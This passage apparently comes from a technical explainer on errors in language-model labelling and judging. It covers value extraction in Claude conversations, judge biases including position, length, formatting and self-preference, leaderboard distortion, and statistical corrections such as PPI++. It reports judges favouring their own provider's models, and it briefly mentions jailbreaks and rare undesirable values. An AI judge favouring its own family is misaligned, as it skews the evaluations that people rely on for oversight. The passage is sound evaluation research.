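Some of these shifts are not errors. Writing quality and chance of success are different things to measure, and an activist may reasonably judge a company differently from its founder. But the shifts do show that a vague instruction leaves what is measured up to the model. Shifts caused by restructuring a sentence are harder to defend, because restructuring is not supposed to change the question.

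The famous names could cause differential error in a real study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether famous investors choose better business models, and the descriptions name the investors. If the names alone raise a language model's ratings, famous investors will appear to choose better even if they choose at random. Removing the names before labelling might help, but repeating the same prompt wouldn't, since the names would have the same effect each time.

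The choice of language model also mattered. Gemini-2.0-Flash picked the first business model every time, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet picked the second 85% of the time. But Camuffo and colleagues used only one pair of business models for these comparisons. The results show how much a label can change, and the shifts would probably be smaller if one business model were clearly better.

### Labelling the values that an AI system expresses

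Researchers also use language models to label the values expressed in text. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response, such as "harm prevention" or "transparency".

"Values in the Wild" began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku removed those that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values expressed by the AI and by the user, and classified how far the AI supported or resisted the user's values. The lists contained 3,307 different AI values. The most common were "helpfulness", found in 23.4% of conversations, and "professionalism", found in 22.9%.

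Human reviewers checked samples of the labels and found that the filter was 94% accurate and that the extracted values accurately represented the conversation 98.8% of the time. A 6% error rate in the filter would still mean about 42,000 wrong decisions among the 700,000 conversations. Checking whether the listed values fit a conversation also detects wrong values better than missing ones.

A modest number of labelling errors would probably not change the finding that Claude often expresses practical values such as helpfulness, although it might change the exact percentages. Findings about rare values are much more sensitive to errors. The study found a few undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations, or about 31 of 308,210. A labeller that wrongly added such a value once in 10,000 conversations would produce as many. The researchers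 used these cases to look for possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and passed them to safety teams. False alarms do less harm in that use than in an estimate of how often Claude expresses these values.

Differential error could affect the links between values and tasks. Huang and colleagues found that "healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. If the labeller infers a value partly from the topic, it may call the same kind of caution "healthy boundaries" in one conversation and "professionalism" in another. The links would then partly reflect the labeller's vocabulary. Statistical significance doesn't rule this out, because consistent labelling habits would also produce significant links.

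The finding that Claude mirrors users' values also depends on the labeller's instructions. The same value appeared on both sides in 20.1% of supportive conversations where the user expressed a value, but in only 1.2% of those where Claude strongly resisted. The prompt for finding AI values included an instruction to look for places where the AI endorses the user's values. If Claude helps a user who cares about authenticity, the labeller can follow that instruction by listing "authenticity" for both. Some of the difference between supportive and resistant conversations therefore comes from the instructions.

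Estimates of how often users bring values into a conversation also depend heavily on how the researcher defines a user's value. When the prompt counted only values that users stated explicitly, about 45% of conversations were labeled as containing them. With the prompt that classified Claude's response, 64% were labeled as containing user values to respond to. Neither figure is necessarily wrong, since the two prompts used different definitions.

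Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour in its own conversations, but suggest that it may also be better at recognising the principles behind them. Both could be true, since a labeller trained on the same principles might easily detect helpfulness and still miss a subtle failure to respect a user's wishes. This matters most for the conclusion that Claude generally supports prosocial values and resists harmful ones, because the same family of models produced both the behaviour and the labels. To test that conclusion, human reviewers would need to label samples of supportive and resistant conversations separately, checking for missed values as well as wrong ones.

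## Biases of language models as judges, and their effect on model rankings

Labelling errors can also affect which AI model people think is best. Developers and leaderboards rely on language models as judges to compare other models. If a judge favours one model's writing style, that model can rise in the ranking without giving better answers.

Judges grade answers in two main ways. In single-answer judging, the judge gives each answer its own score or label. In pairwise judging, it reads a question and two answers, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging suits open-ended tasks, since it is easier to say which of two emails is better than to give each a mark out of ten, but it doesn't show whether either answer is good.

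Zheng and colleagues popularised the use of language models as judges in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions for chatbots. Researchers soon found that these judges favour some answers for reasons unrelated to quality, such as their length or order. More recent work has measured how large these biases are and whether they change model rankings.

### How researchers measure each bias

Good answers often differ from bad ones in several ways at once. For example, longer answers tend to be more thorough, so a judge that prefers them may be right to do so. To isolate a bias, researchers have to change one feature of an answer while keeping its quality the same.

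Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, created pairs of answers that deserved a tie and gave them to five judges. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with a given feature minus the share for the other answer. A score of 0 means no bias, and a score of 1 means the judge always picked the answer with the feature. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* used a harder test. For features such as length and formatting, it took pairs in which people had preferred one answer, added the feature to the rejected answer and removed it from the preferred one. It then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

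Soumik isolated position bias, a preference for the first or second answer, by giving each of the five judges the same answer twice. None favoured either position by more than 0.04, but this is an easy case because a judge can notice that the answers match and call a tie. Order matters more when the answers differ. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five newer judges 4,000 pairs of answers in both orders, and the judges reached the same verdict both times in only 79% to 89% of cases. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, moving the better answer from first place to second made 8% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts wrong, 25% of Kimi-K2's and 53% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. In an extreme case reported by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *OSCAR*, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer more than 99% of the time, whichever answer that was.

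Soumik tested for length bias by pairing a short answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that added no new facts. The test for style bias paired an answer in plain prose with the same content in markdown, the simple code for headings, bold text and bullet points.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
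| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The direction of length bias depends on the judge, so an evaluator can't correct for it without testing that judge. Soumik also paired complete answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that reward padding usually detect missing content.

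The judges might be right to prefer markdown, since it can make an answer easier to read. To check this, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. The two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, but every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to show how much readers in general like markdown.

In the harder test, four strong general-purpose models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi-K2) lost 12% to 22% of their correct verdicts to attractive formatting and 11% to 31% to length. Some of these changes are random. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by about 22 points. Stronger judges are therefore much less biased overall, though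 high accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't guarantee low bias. Two of the reward models in the study (judges that return a single score, often for use in training) were almost equally accurate at about 83%, but one lost 11% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23%.

A judge's preference for its own outputs is harder to isolate, because a researcher can't change which model wrote an answer without changing the answer. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models favour their own text. Han and Kim tested more broadly whether judges favour models from their own provider. They counted a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5, and measured how much better each provider's models did with the judge than with human voters on the same answers. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured Anthropic's models over other providers' by 0.17 more than the voters did, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 0.13. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite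 favoured Google's by 0.19. Claude Haiku 4.5 was biased against Anthropic's models (−0.14), and GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's (−0.04).

Self-preference may not explain all of this. Haiku, an Anthropic model, favoured Google's models almost as much as Google's own Flash-Lite did (0.13 against 0.16). The voters had ranked a Google model first and Anthropic's three models last. Both judges may have been more consistent than individual voters, which would exaggerate the gaps the voters saw between models.

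That can't explain why Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's models, which the voters had ranked at the bottom. But GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's models even more than they did, by 0.25. Some of the apparent self-preference may therefore be a preference for Claude models' writing style, which judges from other providers can share.

Judges' readiness to approve wrong answers mainly affects single-answer judging, and measuring it requires answers that people have already marked as right or wrong. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged each other's feedback. The judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback (sensitivity) but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback (specificity).

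Such a judge can look accurate because most feedback is valid. If 90% of a model's feedback is valid, a judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity labels 89% of it correctly. But the judge passes 93.9% of that model's feedback and 89.7% of the feedback from a model with only 70% valid, so a 20-point difference in quality shrinks to about 4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best specificity of the 14, at 53.5%, but also the lowest sensitivity, at 83.8%.

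Judges probably have other biases that nobody has listed. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, automated the search for them. A "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers to include a known bias, collects the cases where this misleads the judge, and checks the judge's explanations for signs of new biases, which it then tests on other questions. This process found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models, such as a preference for unusual information. Any rise in the judge's error rate was enough to count as a bias, so some of these may be noise. But Lai and colleagues also used the method to build a harder benchmark, on which four of five strong judges did no better than guessing.

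### From biased verdicts to a wrong ranking

Many leaderboards turn pairwise verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength, θ, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a model that is one point stronger wins about 73% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded verdicts. These strengths can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as other comparisons connect them.

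Suppose a judge gives every model from its own family a bonus, λ. When it compares a family member A with an outside model B, the strength difference in the formula becomes θA − θB + λ. The standard Bradley–Terry model has no term for the bonus, so fitting it adds λ to the estimated strength of every model in the family. These inflated estimates fit the verdicts perfectly, so checking the fit doesn't reveal the bias.

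*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) added terms for several biases to the formula and estimated them from GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench.

| Bias | Estimate | Effect when two answers are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Position | −0.165 | The first answer wins 46% of the time |
| Length, per standard deviation | +0.163 | The longer answer wins 54% of the time |
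| Same family as the judge | +0.411 | The family member wins 60% of the time |

With a bonus of 0.411, a model from the judge's family that should win only 40% of its comparisons with an outside rival would appear equal to it. The bonus is worth about 71 points on the Elo scale, which many leaderboards use. The rankings with and without the corrections had a Kendall's τ (the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders) of 0.80, so the corrections reversed the order of about one pair in ten.

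These estimates are less certain than they look. The published 95% interval for position runs from −0.253 to +0.076, which includes zero. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since an interval centred on −0.165 would end at about −0.077. The paper gives no interval for the family estimate. Removing the family bonus should lower the scores of the models that received it, but Katoch and colleagues report that models affiliated with the judge's provider had the largest upward corrections. The corrections for position and length may have outweighed the one for family, but the paper doesn't show this.

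Family preference is also hard to separate from real quality. If GPT-4 is the only judge, a bias toward OpenAI's models produces the same verdicts as a real advantage of the same size. Liu and colleagues proved that adding judges from a second family doesn't solve the problem if every model in the ranking belongs to one of those two families. Suppose families A and B each have one model and one judge, and both judges split their verdicts evenly. The models may be equally good and the judges unbiased. Or A's model may be better, with B's judge favoring its own family enough to cancel the advantage and A's judge biased against its own family by the same amount. A judge from a third family can help distinguish these cases.

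If an evaluator shows each pair in both orders, position bias gives no model an unfair lead, but it shrinks the measured gaps between models. Liu and colleagues showed that when two models are close in quality, the measured gap in strength is about 1 − D² times the true gap, where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good answers than the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so only 36% of the gap remains. A model that should win 60% of its comparisons then wins only about 54%.

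Position bias acts like non-differential error when each model appears equally often in each position. Family preference is differential and can reverse a ranking, and position bias becomes differential too if some models appear in the favoured position more often than others. On MT-Bench, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and Katoch and colleagues found that the judge favoured second answers. Liu and colleagues analysed MT-Bench verdicts from 20 judges. Claude-v1 came first when they ignored position, but GPT-4 came first when they corrected for it, as it did in human votes.

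The shrinkage can also mislead evaluators about which judges to trust. Some ranking methods give less weight to judges whose verdicts respond weakly to differences in quality. On another dataset, Mixtral-8x7B seemed to be the second least responsive of 20 judges, but it rose to 15th once Liu and colleagues allowed for its position bias. An evaluator who dropped it would have discarded useful verdicts.

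Collecting more verdicts doesn't fix either problem. In simulations with several biases, Liu and colleagues found that 95% intervals from a statistical model without bias terms contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 verdicts and 36% with 10,000. With the bias terms, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But the simulated judges had exactly the biases that the model had terms for, and a real judge may have others.

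### What happens when the judge changes

Evaluators without human labels often check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested how well this check works, using answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. They took 4,000 of these "battles" from votes cast in 2025, covering nine models in 33 pairs. Five judges then compared the same answers in both orders. If a judge's choice changed with the order, the verdict counted as a tie.

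Han and Kim preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and analysis before they collected the main verdicts. Earlier research suggested that judges could disagree with people about many individual answers and still rank the models similarly, so Han and Kim predicted a median Cohen's κ below 0.6 and a median Kendall's τ above 0.8. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance on individual verdicts, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

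| Judge | κ with human votes | τ with human ranking | Correct conclusions about pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |

The median κ was 0.22, so agreement on individual answers was low, as predicted. But the median τ was only 0.67, with a range of 0.17 to 0.89. The nine models form 36 pairs. The best judges reversed two of these relative to the human ranking, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15. Without Luna, the median τ was 0.78, still just below the predicted level.

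The κ is low partly because of how the study handled ties. Han and Kim left out battles that the voter called a tie, but the judges could still call a tie, and did in 12% to 22% of battles. Each of these ties counted as a disagreement with the voter.

The table's last column covers the 23 pairs for which the human votes showed a statistically significant winner. It gives the number of these pairs for which the judge also found a significant winner, and how often the two winners matched. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right about 22 pairs and wrong about the same one. Checking one judge against the other therefore could not reveal the error, and their agreement made the wrong conclusion look more reliable.

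Checking against a second judge did help with Luna, which was right in only 7 of its 14 conclusions. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku shared, 7 of 8 were right, but this left 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. On average across Haiku, Luna, Flash-Lite and their combinations, requiring agreement raised the share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%, and all of this gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Disagreement between judges is a useful warning, but a result can still be wrong when they agree. Without human labels, an evaluator also can't tell which judge is unreliable.

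More verdicts from the same judge didn't solve this problem either. Even with up to 100 verdicts each, Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to reliably find the voters' choice in 6, 8 and 16 of the 23 pairs, respectively. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to find it reliably in 22 pairs, while human voters needed 50 or more for eight of them. A good judge can therefore be cheaper and less noisy than human votes, but an evaluator needs some human labels to identify one.

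The human votes are an imperfect standard. Each battle has one vote from one person, which records what that person liked rather than which answer was correct. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where none of them declared a tie, while Han and Kim would expect 3.5% if the judges' disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, but competent judges would also all disagree with a voter who picked an answer that most people would consider worse. Since the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about the 23 pairs, where many votes average out, Han and Kim think that noise in the votes explains a substantial part of the shared disagreement.

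The study is also small, and its most striking result depends on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim can't tell whether the model or this setting caused its poor results. They had planned to use a sixth judge but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing some of the results. The larger Claude models agreed less with voters than the smaller one did, possibly because they gave more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the study didn't test this.

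The same problem arises when an evaluator upgrades to a new version of a judge. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are valid. A judge with the typical error rates in the Singapore study, 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity, would pass 92% of them. A judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rates in that study would pass 76%. A developer who switched from the first judge to the second would see the score fall by about 15 points on the same answers. The new score is closer to the true 80%, but the developer could easily mistake the drop for a decline in the model. To avoid this, evaluators can keep old answers and grade them again with the new judge before comparing scores over time.

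### Why adding judges helps less than expected

If different judges make different mistakes, a vote among them should cancel some of them out. Verga and colleagues proposed such panels in 2024, using models from several families. Three judges that are each right 80% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 90% of the time if their errors were independent.

However, judges often make the same mistakes. If the errors of nine judges have a correlation of about 0.44, their average is no more precise than that of two independent judges. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which found strongly correlated errors on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and in which the best single judge did at least as well as the panel. In Han and Kim's own data, a majority vote of all five judges had a τ of 0.78 with the human ranking,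 lower than the 0.89 that Haiku and Flash-Lite each achieved alone. A panel still protects evaluators who can't identify the best judge from choosing one as poor as Luna.

A unanimous verdict isn't necessarily correct either. Han and Kim describe an analysis by the team that runs Chatbot Arena, in which twelve models judged 1,460 battles from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Single votes are noisy, so this figure doesn't show whether the judges or the voter made the better choice.

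Majority voting is least useful when all the judges share the same bias. In the Singapore study, the worst error in estimating the share of valid feedback was 17.6% with a single judge and 14.8% with a majority vote of all 14, because most of the judges approved most of the bad feedback. Rejecting feedback if at least 4 of the 14 judges objected cut the worst error to 2.8%, because objections from such lenient judges are rare and therefore informative. The right number of objections depends on how lenient the judges are, since stricter judges would reject too much good feedback under the same rule. Using human labels to model each judge's errors, which the next section explains, reduced the worst error further, to 1.2%.

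### Do better prompts and procedures remove the biases?

Evaluators can also try to make a single judge less biased. Soumik compared nine ways of doing this, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving the judge a list of criteria to score, and running each comparison in both orders and declaring a tie if the verdicts differed. A combined method used all three.

The combined method worked best on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human labels. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0% and Llama 3.3-70B's from 65.0% to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash then had the highest agreement of any judge, at about a fifteenth of the price of Claude Sonnet 4, so a good procedure can matter more than an expensive judge. Llama's gain is less certain than Claude's and Flash's because it was no longer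 statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The same procedure can lower accuracy on other tasks. LLMBar is a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Running comparisons in both orders reduced GPT-4o's accuracy there from 73% to 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 84% to 76%. When a judge picked the right answer in only one order, the rule recorded a tie, which always counts as wrong on this benchmark. For a ranking, such a tie may be preferable to a verdict that depends on the order. Step-by-step reasoning did not lower any judge's accuracy on LLMBar, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 74% to 87%.

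A judge can agree with people more often without becoming less biased. Under the combined method, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the preference to 0.49, which is still large. None of the methods reduced length bias in every judge. A developer could adopt the combined method, see higher agreement and still have a leaderboard that rewards formatting. Soumik recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging, or telling the judge to ignore formatting.

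Soumik's judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may respond differently. Developers can also train judges to resist biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* reports that training on examples with deliberately added biases reduced the judges' biases and largely preserved their general accuracy. This training should work best for biases developers already know about, which is one reason to search for unknown ones automatically.

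### Judging research proposals

Judging is hardest for language models where even experts struggle to agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. To do safety research on their own, AI systems will need to choose which ideas are worth pursuing, and no program can check that choice.

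Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for preferences that the researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

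Anthropic's Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences most often, at 60% of the time, and the other models ranged from about 41% to just below 60%. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would match them 77% of the time. For each pair, they picked a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person who set the label, then checked whether the proposal preferred by the label got the higher score. This probably underestimates human agreement slightly, because the two scores could come from different people, one of whom might be a stricter marker. In the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

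With only 92 pairs, a model has to score about 60% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and Fable 5 scored only just above that. The researchers also had an advantage because, unlike the models, they could talk to a colleague before settling on a score. The comparison includes only pairs on which a researcher felt confident and saw a large difference, so both people and models would probably do worse on typical proposals.

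Some of the models' errors were systematic. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, the probability a model assigned to one of them changed by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging the two orders didn't fully solve this, since the models that changed most still tended to score worst. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. This seemed to drive 42% of their choices when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when they answered different questions. Removing the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, but that is only about three more correct choices out of 18 pairs.

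Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, matching the researchers 69% of the time. It was also the only model that improved consistently with more reasoning, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models at other tasks. But each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

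## Correcting scores and regressions with a small set of human labels

An evaluator can correct a score for a classifier's errors without checking every label by hand. People label a small calibration set that the classifier has also labelled, and the evaluator uses it to measure the classifier's errors and remove their average effect from the score. This doesn't repair individual labels, and it assumes that the human labels are correct.

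### Two ways to recover the true rate

The oldest correction inverts the formula for the naive rate, p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening. In the running example, the classifier has a specificity of 0.95 and a J of 0.85, and it flags 9.25% of actions. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate leaves 4.25%, and dividing by 0.85 gives the true rate of 5%.

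The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set, and small mistakes in specificity matter when harm is rare. Estimating specificity as 0.96 instead of 0.95 would raise the corrected harm rate from 5% to 6.1%, while overestimating sensitivity by five points would only lower it to 4.7%. If J is close to zero, dividing by it magnifies every error.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity or specificity at all. People label a random sample of the items, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The evaluator then adds the average difference between the human and classifier labels to the classifier's overall mean:

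θ = p + average of (human label − classifier label)

A typical random sample of 1,000 actions contains 50 harmful ones. The classifier misses 5 of them and wrongly flags 47 or 48 harmless actions, so it overestimates the harmful share by 4.25 percentage points on average. Subtracting this from the classifier's 9.25% again gives 5%. The correction works whatever causes the errors, because a random sample contains them in the same proportions as the full set, apart from chance.

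A tuned version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the classifier to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

θ = human mean in the sample + λ × (classifier's mean overall − classifier's mean in the sample)

Suppose the sample of 1,000 contains 101 flagged actions (10.1%) and 54 harmful ones. Using only the human labels, the estimated harmful rate is 5.4%. But the share of flagged actions in the sample is 0.85 points too high, and flagged actions are more often harmful, so 5.4% is probably too high. If the classifier has labelled far more actions than people have, the best λ is the share of flagged actions that are harmful minus the share of unflagged actions that are harmful, which is 0.48 here. The estimate becomes 5.4 − 0.48 × 0.85, or 5.0%. Setting λ to 0 would ignore the classifier, and setting it to 1 would give ordinary PPI.

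### Which correction is most precise?

All three methods recover the true rate on average in large samples, but they differ in how much their estimates vary from sample to sample. The table shows the standard errors in the running example if people label 1,000 random actions and the classifier labels a practically unlimited number.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.69 |
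| Rogan–Gladen | 0.83 |
| PPI | 0.71 |
| PPI++ | 0.53 |

In this example, the evaluator would do better to use the human labels alone than to use Rogan–Gladen or ordinary PPI. The classifier mislabels 5.25% of actions and only 5% are harmful, so measuring its average error is as hard as measuring harm directly. Rogan–Gladen does worse still because it uses the human labels only to estimate the classifier's error rates, even though the share of harmful actions in a random labeled sample also estimates the true rate of harm.

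Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this order holds generally. With a random calibration sample and an imperfect but informative judge, Rogan–Gladen always has a higher variance than PPI in large samples. PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible for any standard estimator with yes-or-no labels and no further assumptions. In their simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

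Another test of the methods used human votes from Chatbot Arena, where Claude Opus 4 had faced three other models in 414 to 494 battles each. A random tenth of the votes served as the calibration set, and two OpenAI models were the judges. For some combinations of judge and opponent, the naive 90% interval for Claude's win rate never contained the true value. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were nearly useless because they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

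This comparison lacks a baseline that uses the human votes alone. A simple 90% interval from the same 41 to 49 votes would be at most about 0.26 wide, so the judges may not have added any precision. The judges' J in the calibration data was only 0.14 to 0.46.

Lee and colleagues, who recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction, worked out when it beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 even in the easiest case, where half the answers are correct, and about 0.96 if only 5% are correct.

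### When the calibration set has a different mix

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen despite its higher variance because it still works when the calibration set contains a different share of positives than the data being evaluated. Such differences arise because evaluators often reuse an old calibration set or deliberately fill one with failures so they have enough to study.

Suppose half of the calibration actions are harmful. The classifier misses 10% of the harmful half and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless half, so its labels understate the harm rate in the calibration set by 2.5 points. PPI would add those 2.5 points to the naive rate and give 11.75%, which is worse than making no correction. PPI++, with λ chosen from the same calibration set, would give about 17%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 5%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common harm is.

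Lee and colleagues simulated testing a model whose true accuracy was 50%, and varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Of the methods they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased across that range.

However, Rogan–Gladen assumes that the classifier's error rates on harmful and harmless actions are the same in the calibration set as in the set being scored. This can fail if the calibration set was built from blatant cases. A classifier might catch 98% of those but only 90% of the harmful actions that occur in practice. When error rates depend on a known feature, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting separately within groups of similar items. For a score that matters, using PPI++ with a new random sample is safer than using Rogan–Gladen with an old calibration set, because PPI++ requires no assumption about the classifier.

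### How many human labels can a judge save?

With a random calibration sample and unlimited judge labels, the share of human labels that PPI++ saves equals the squared correlation between the human and judge labels. This follows from a variance formula in Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. The squared correlation is also the product of the two slope factors in the earlier table. In the running example, these factors are 0.85 and 0.48, so PPI++ saves 41% of the human labels, and 1,000 human labels with the classifier give the same precision as about 1,700 human labels alone.

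The saving depends on how common harmful actions are. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 72% if half of all actions were harmful, but only 13% if 1% were. Evaluators therefore save least when measuring rare failures, for which human labelling is most expensive.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that a judge no more accurate than the system it judges can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to the running example, since 95% of the agent's actions are harmless and the classifier labels 94.75% of actions correctly.

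A simple case shows where the half comes from. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are harmful and the classifier mislabels 1% of actions. The classifier is most useful if all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 2% of actions, and half of the flags are right, which gives a squared correlation of about one half. Any missed harm would lower the correlation. If the classifier made half as many mistakes, the saving could reach two thirds.

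The limit matters most for the strongest models, because there may be no better model to judge them. For weaker models, a strong judge can save many more human labels, but the evaluator still needs some to measure the judge's errors.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimates what share of a search engine's top four results were relevant. With human labels for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding judgements from Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, on 60,000 more queries reduced it to 3.50, about the same as having human labels for 48 queries. The judgements cost $946, but using only 3,000 of the additional queries gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $50.

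### Comparing two agents

A correction that works for one agent can be misleading for another. In the earlier example where the safer agent looked worse, the true rates were 5% for A and 4% for B, but the naive rates were 9.25% and 11.28% because specificity was 0.95 for A and 0.92 for B.

Suppose the evaluator has human labels only for A and uses A's error rates to correct both scores. A's corrected rate is 5%, which is right, but B's is (11.28 − 5) / 0.85, or 7.4%, when its true rate is 4%. The correction makes the comparison worse, because B now appears to do 2.4 points more harm than A, up from 2.0 before.

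This happens because both corrections subtract the same false positive rate, which cancels out when the evaluator compares the agents and leaves the naive gap divided by J. A gap in the wrong direction therefore stays in the wrong direction and gets larger. If J were 0.4, the gap would grow to 2.5 times its size. Using B's own error rates would give the right answer, since (11.28% − 8%) / 0.82 = 4%.

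Sharing error rates across models could let a developer evaluate each new model without new human labels. Fiedler (2026) tested this practice in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The gold labels came from the benchmark's answer key, so disagreement between human labelers could not affect the results.

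A third of the questions served as the calibration set. For the shared correction, Fiedler used gold labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma a new one. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 71.8% for Qwen. The table shows the estimated difference with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | |
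| Naive | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

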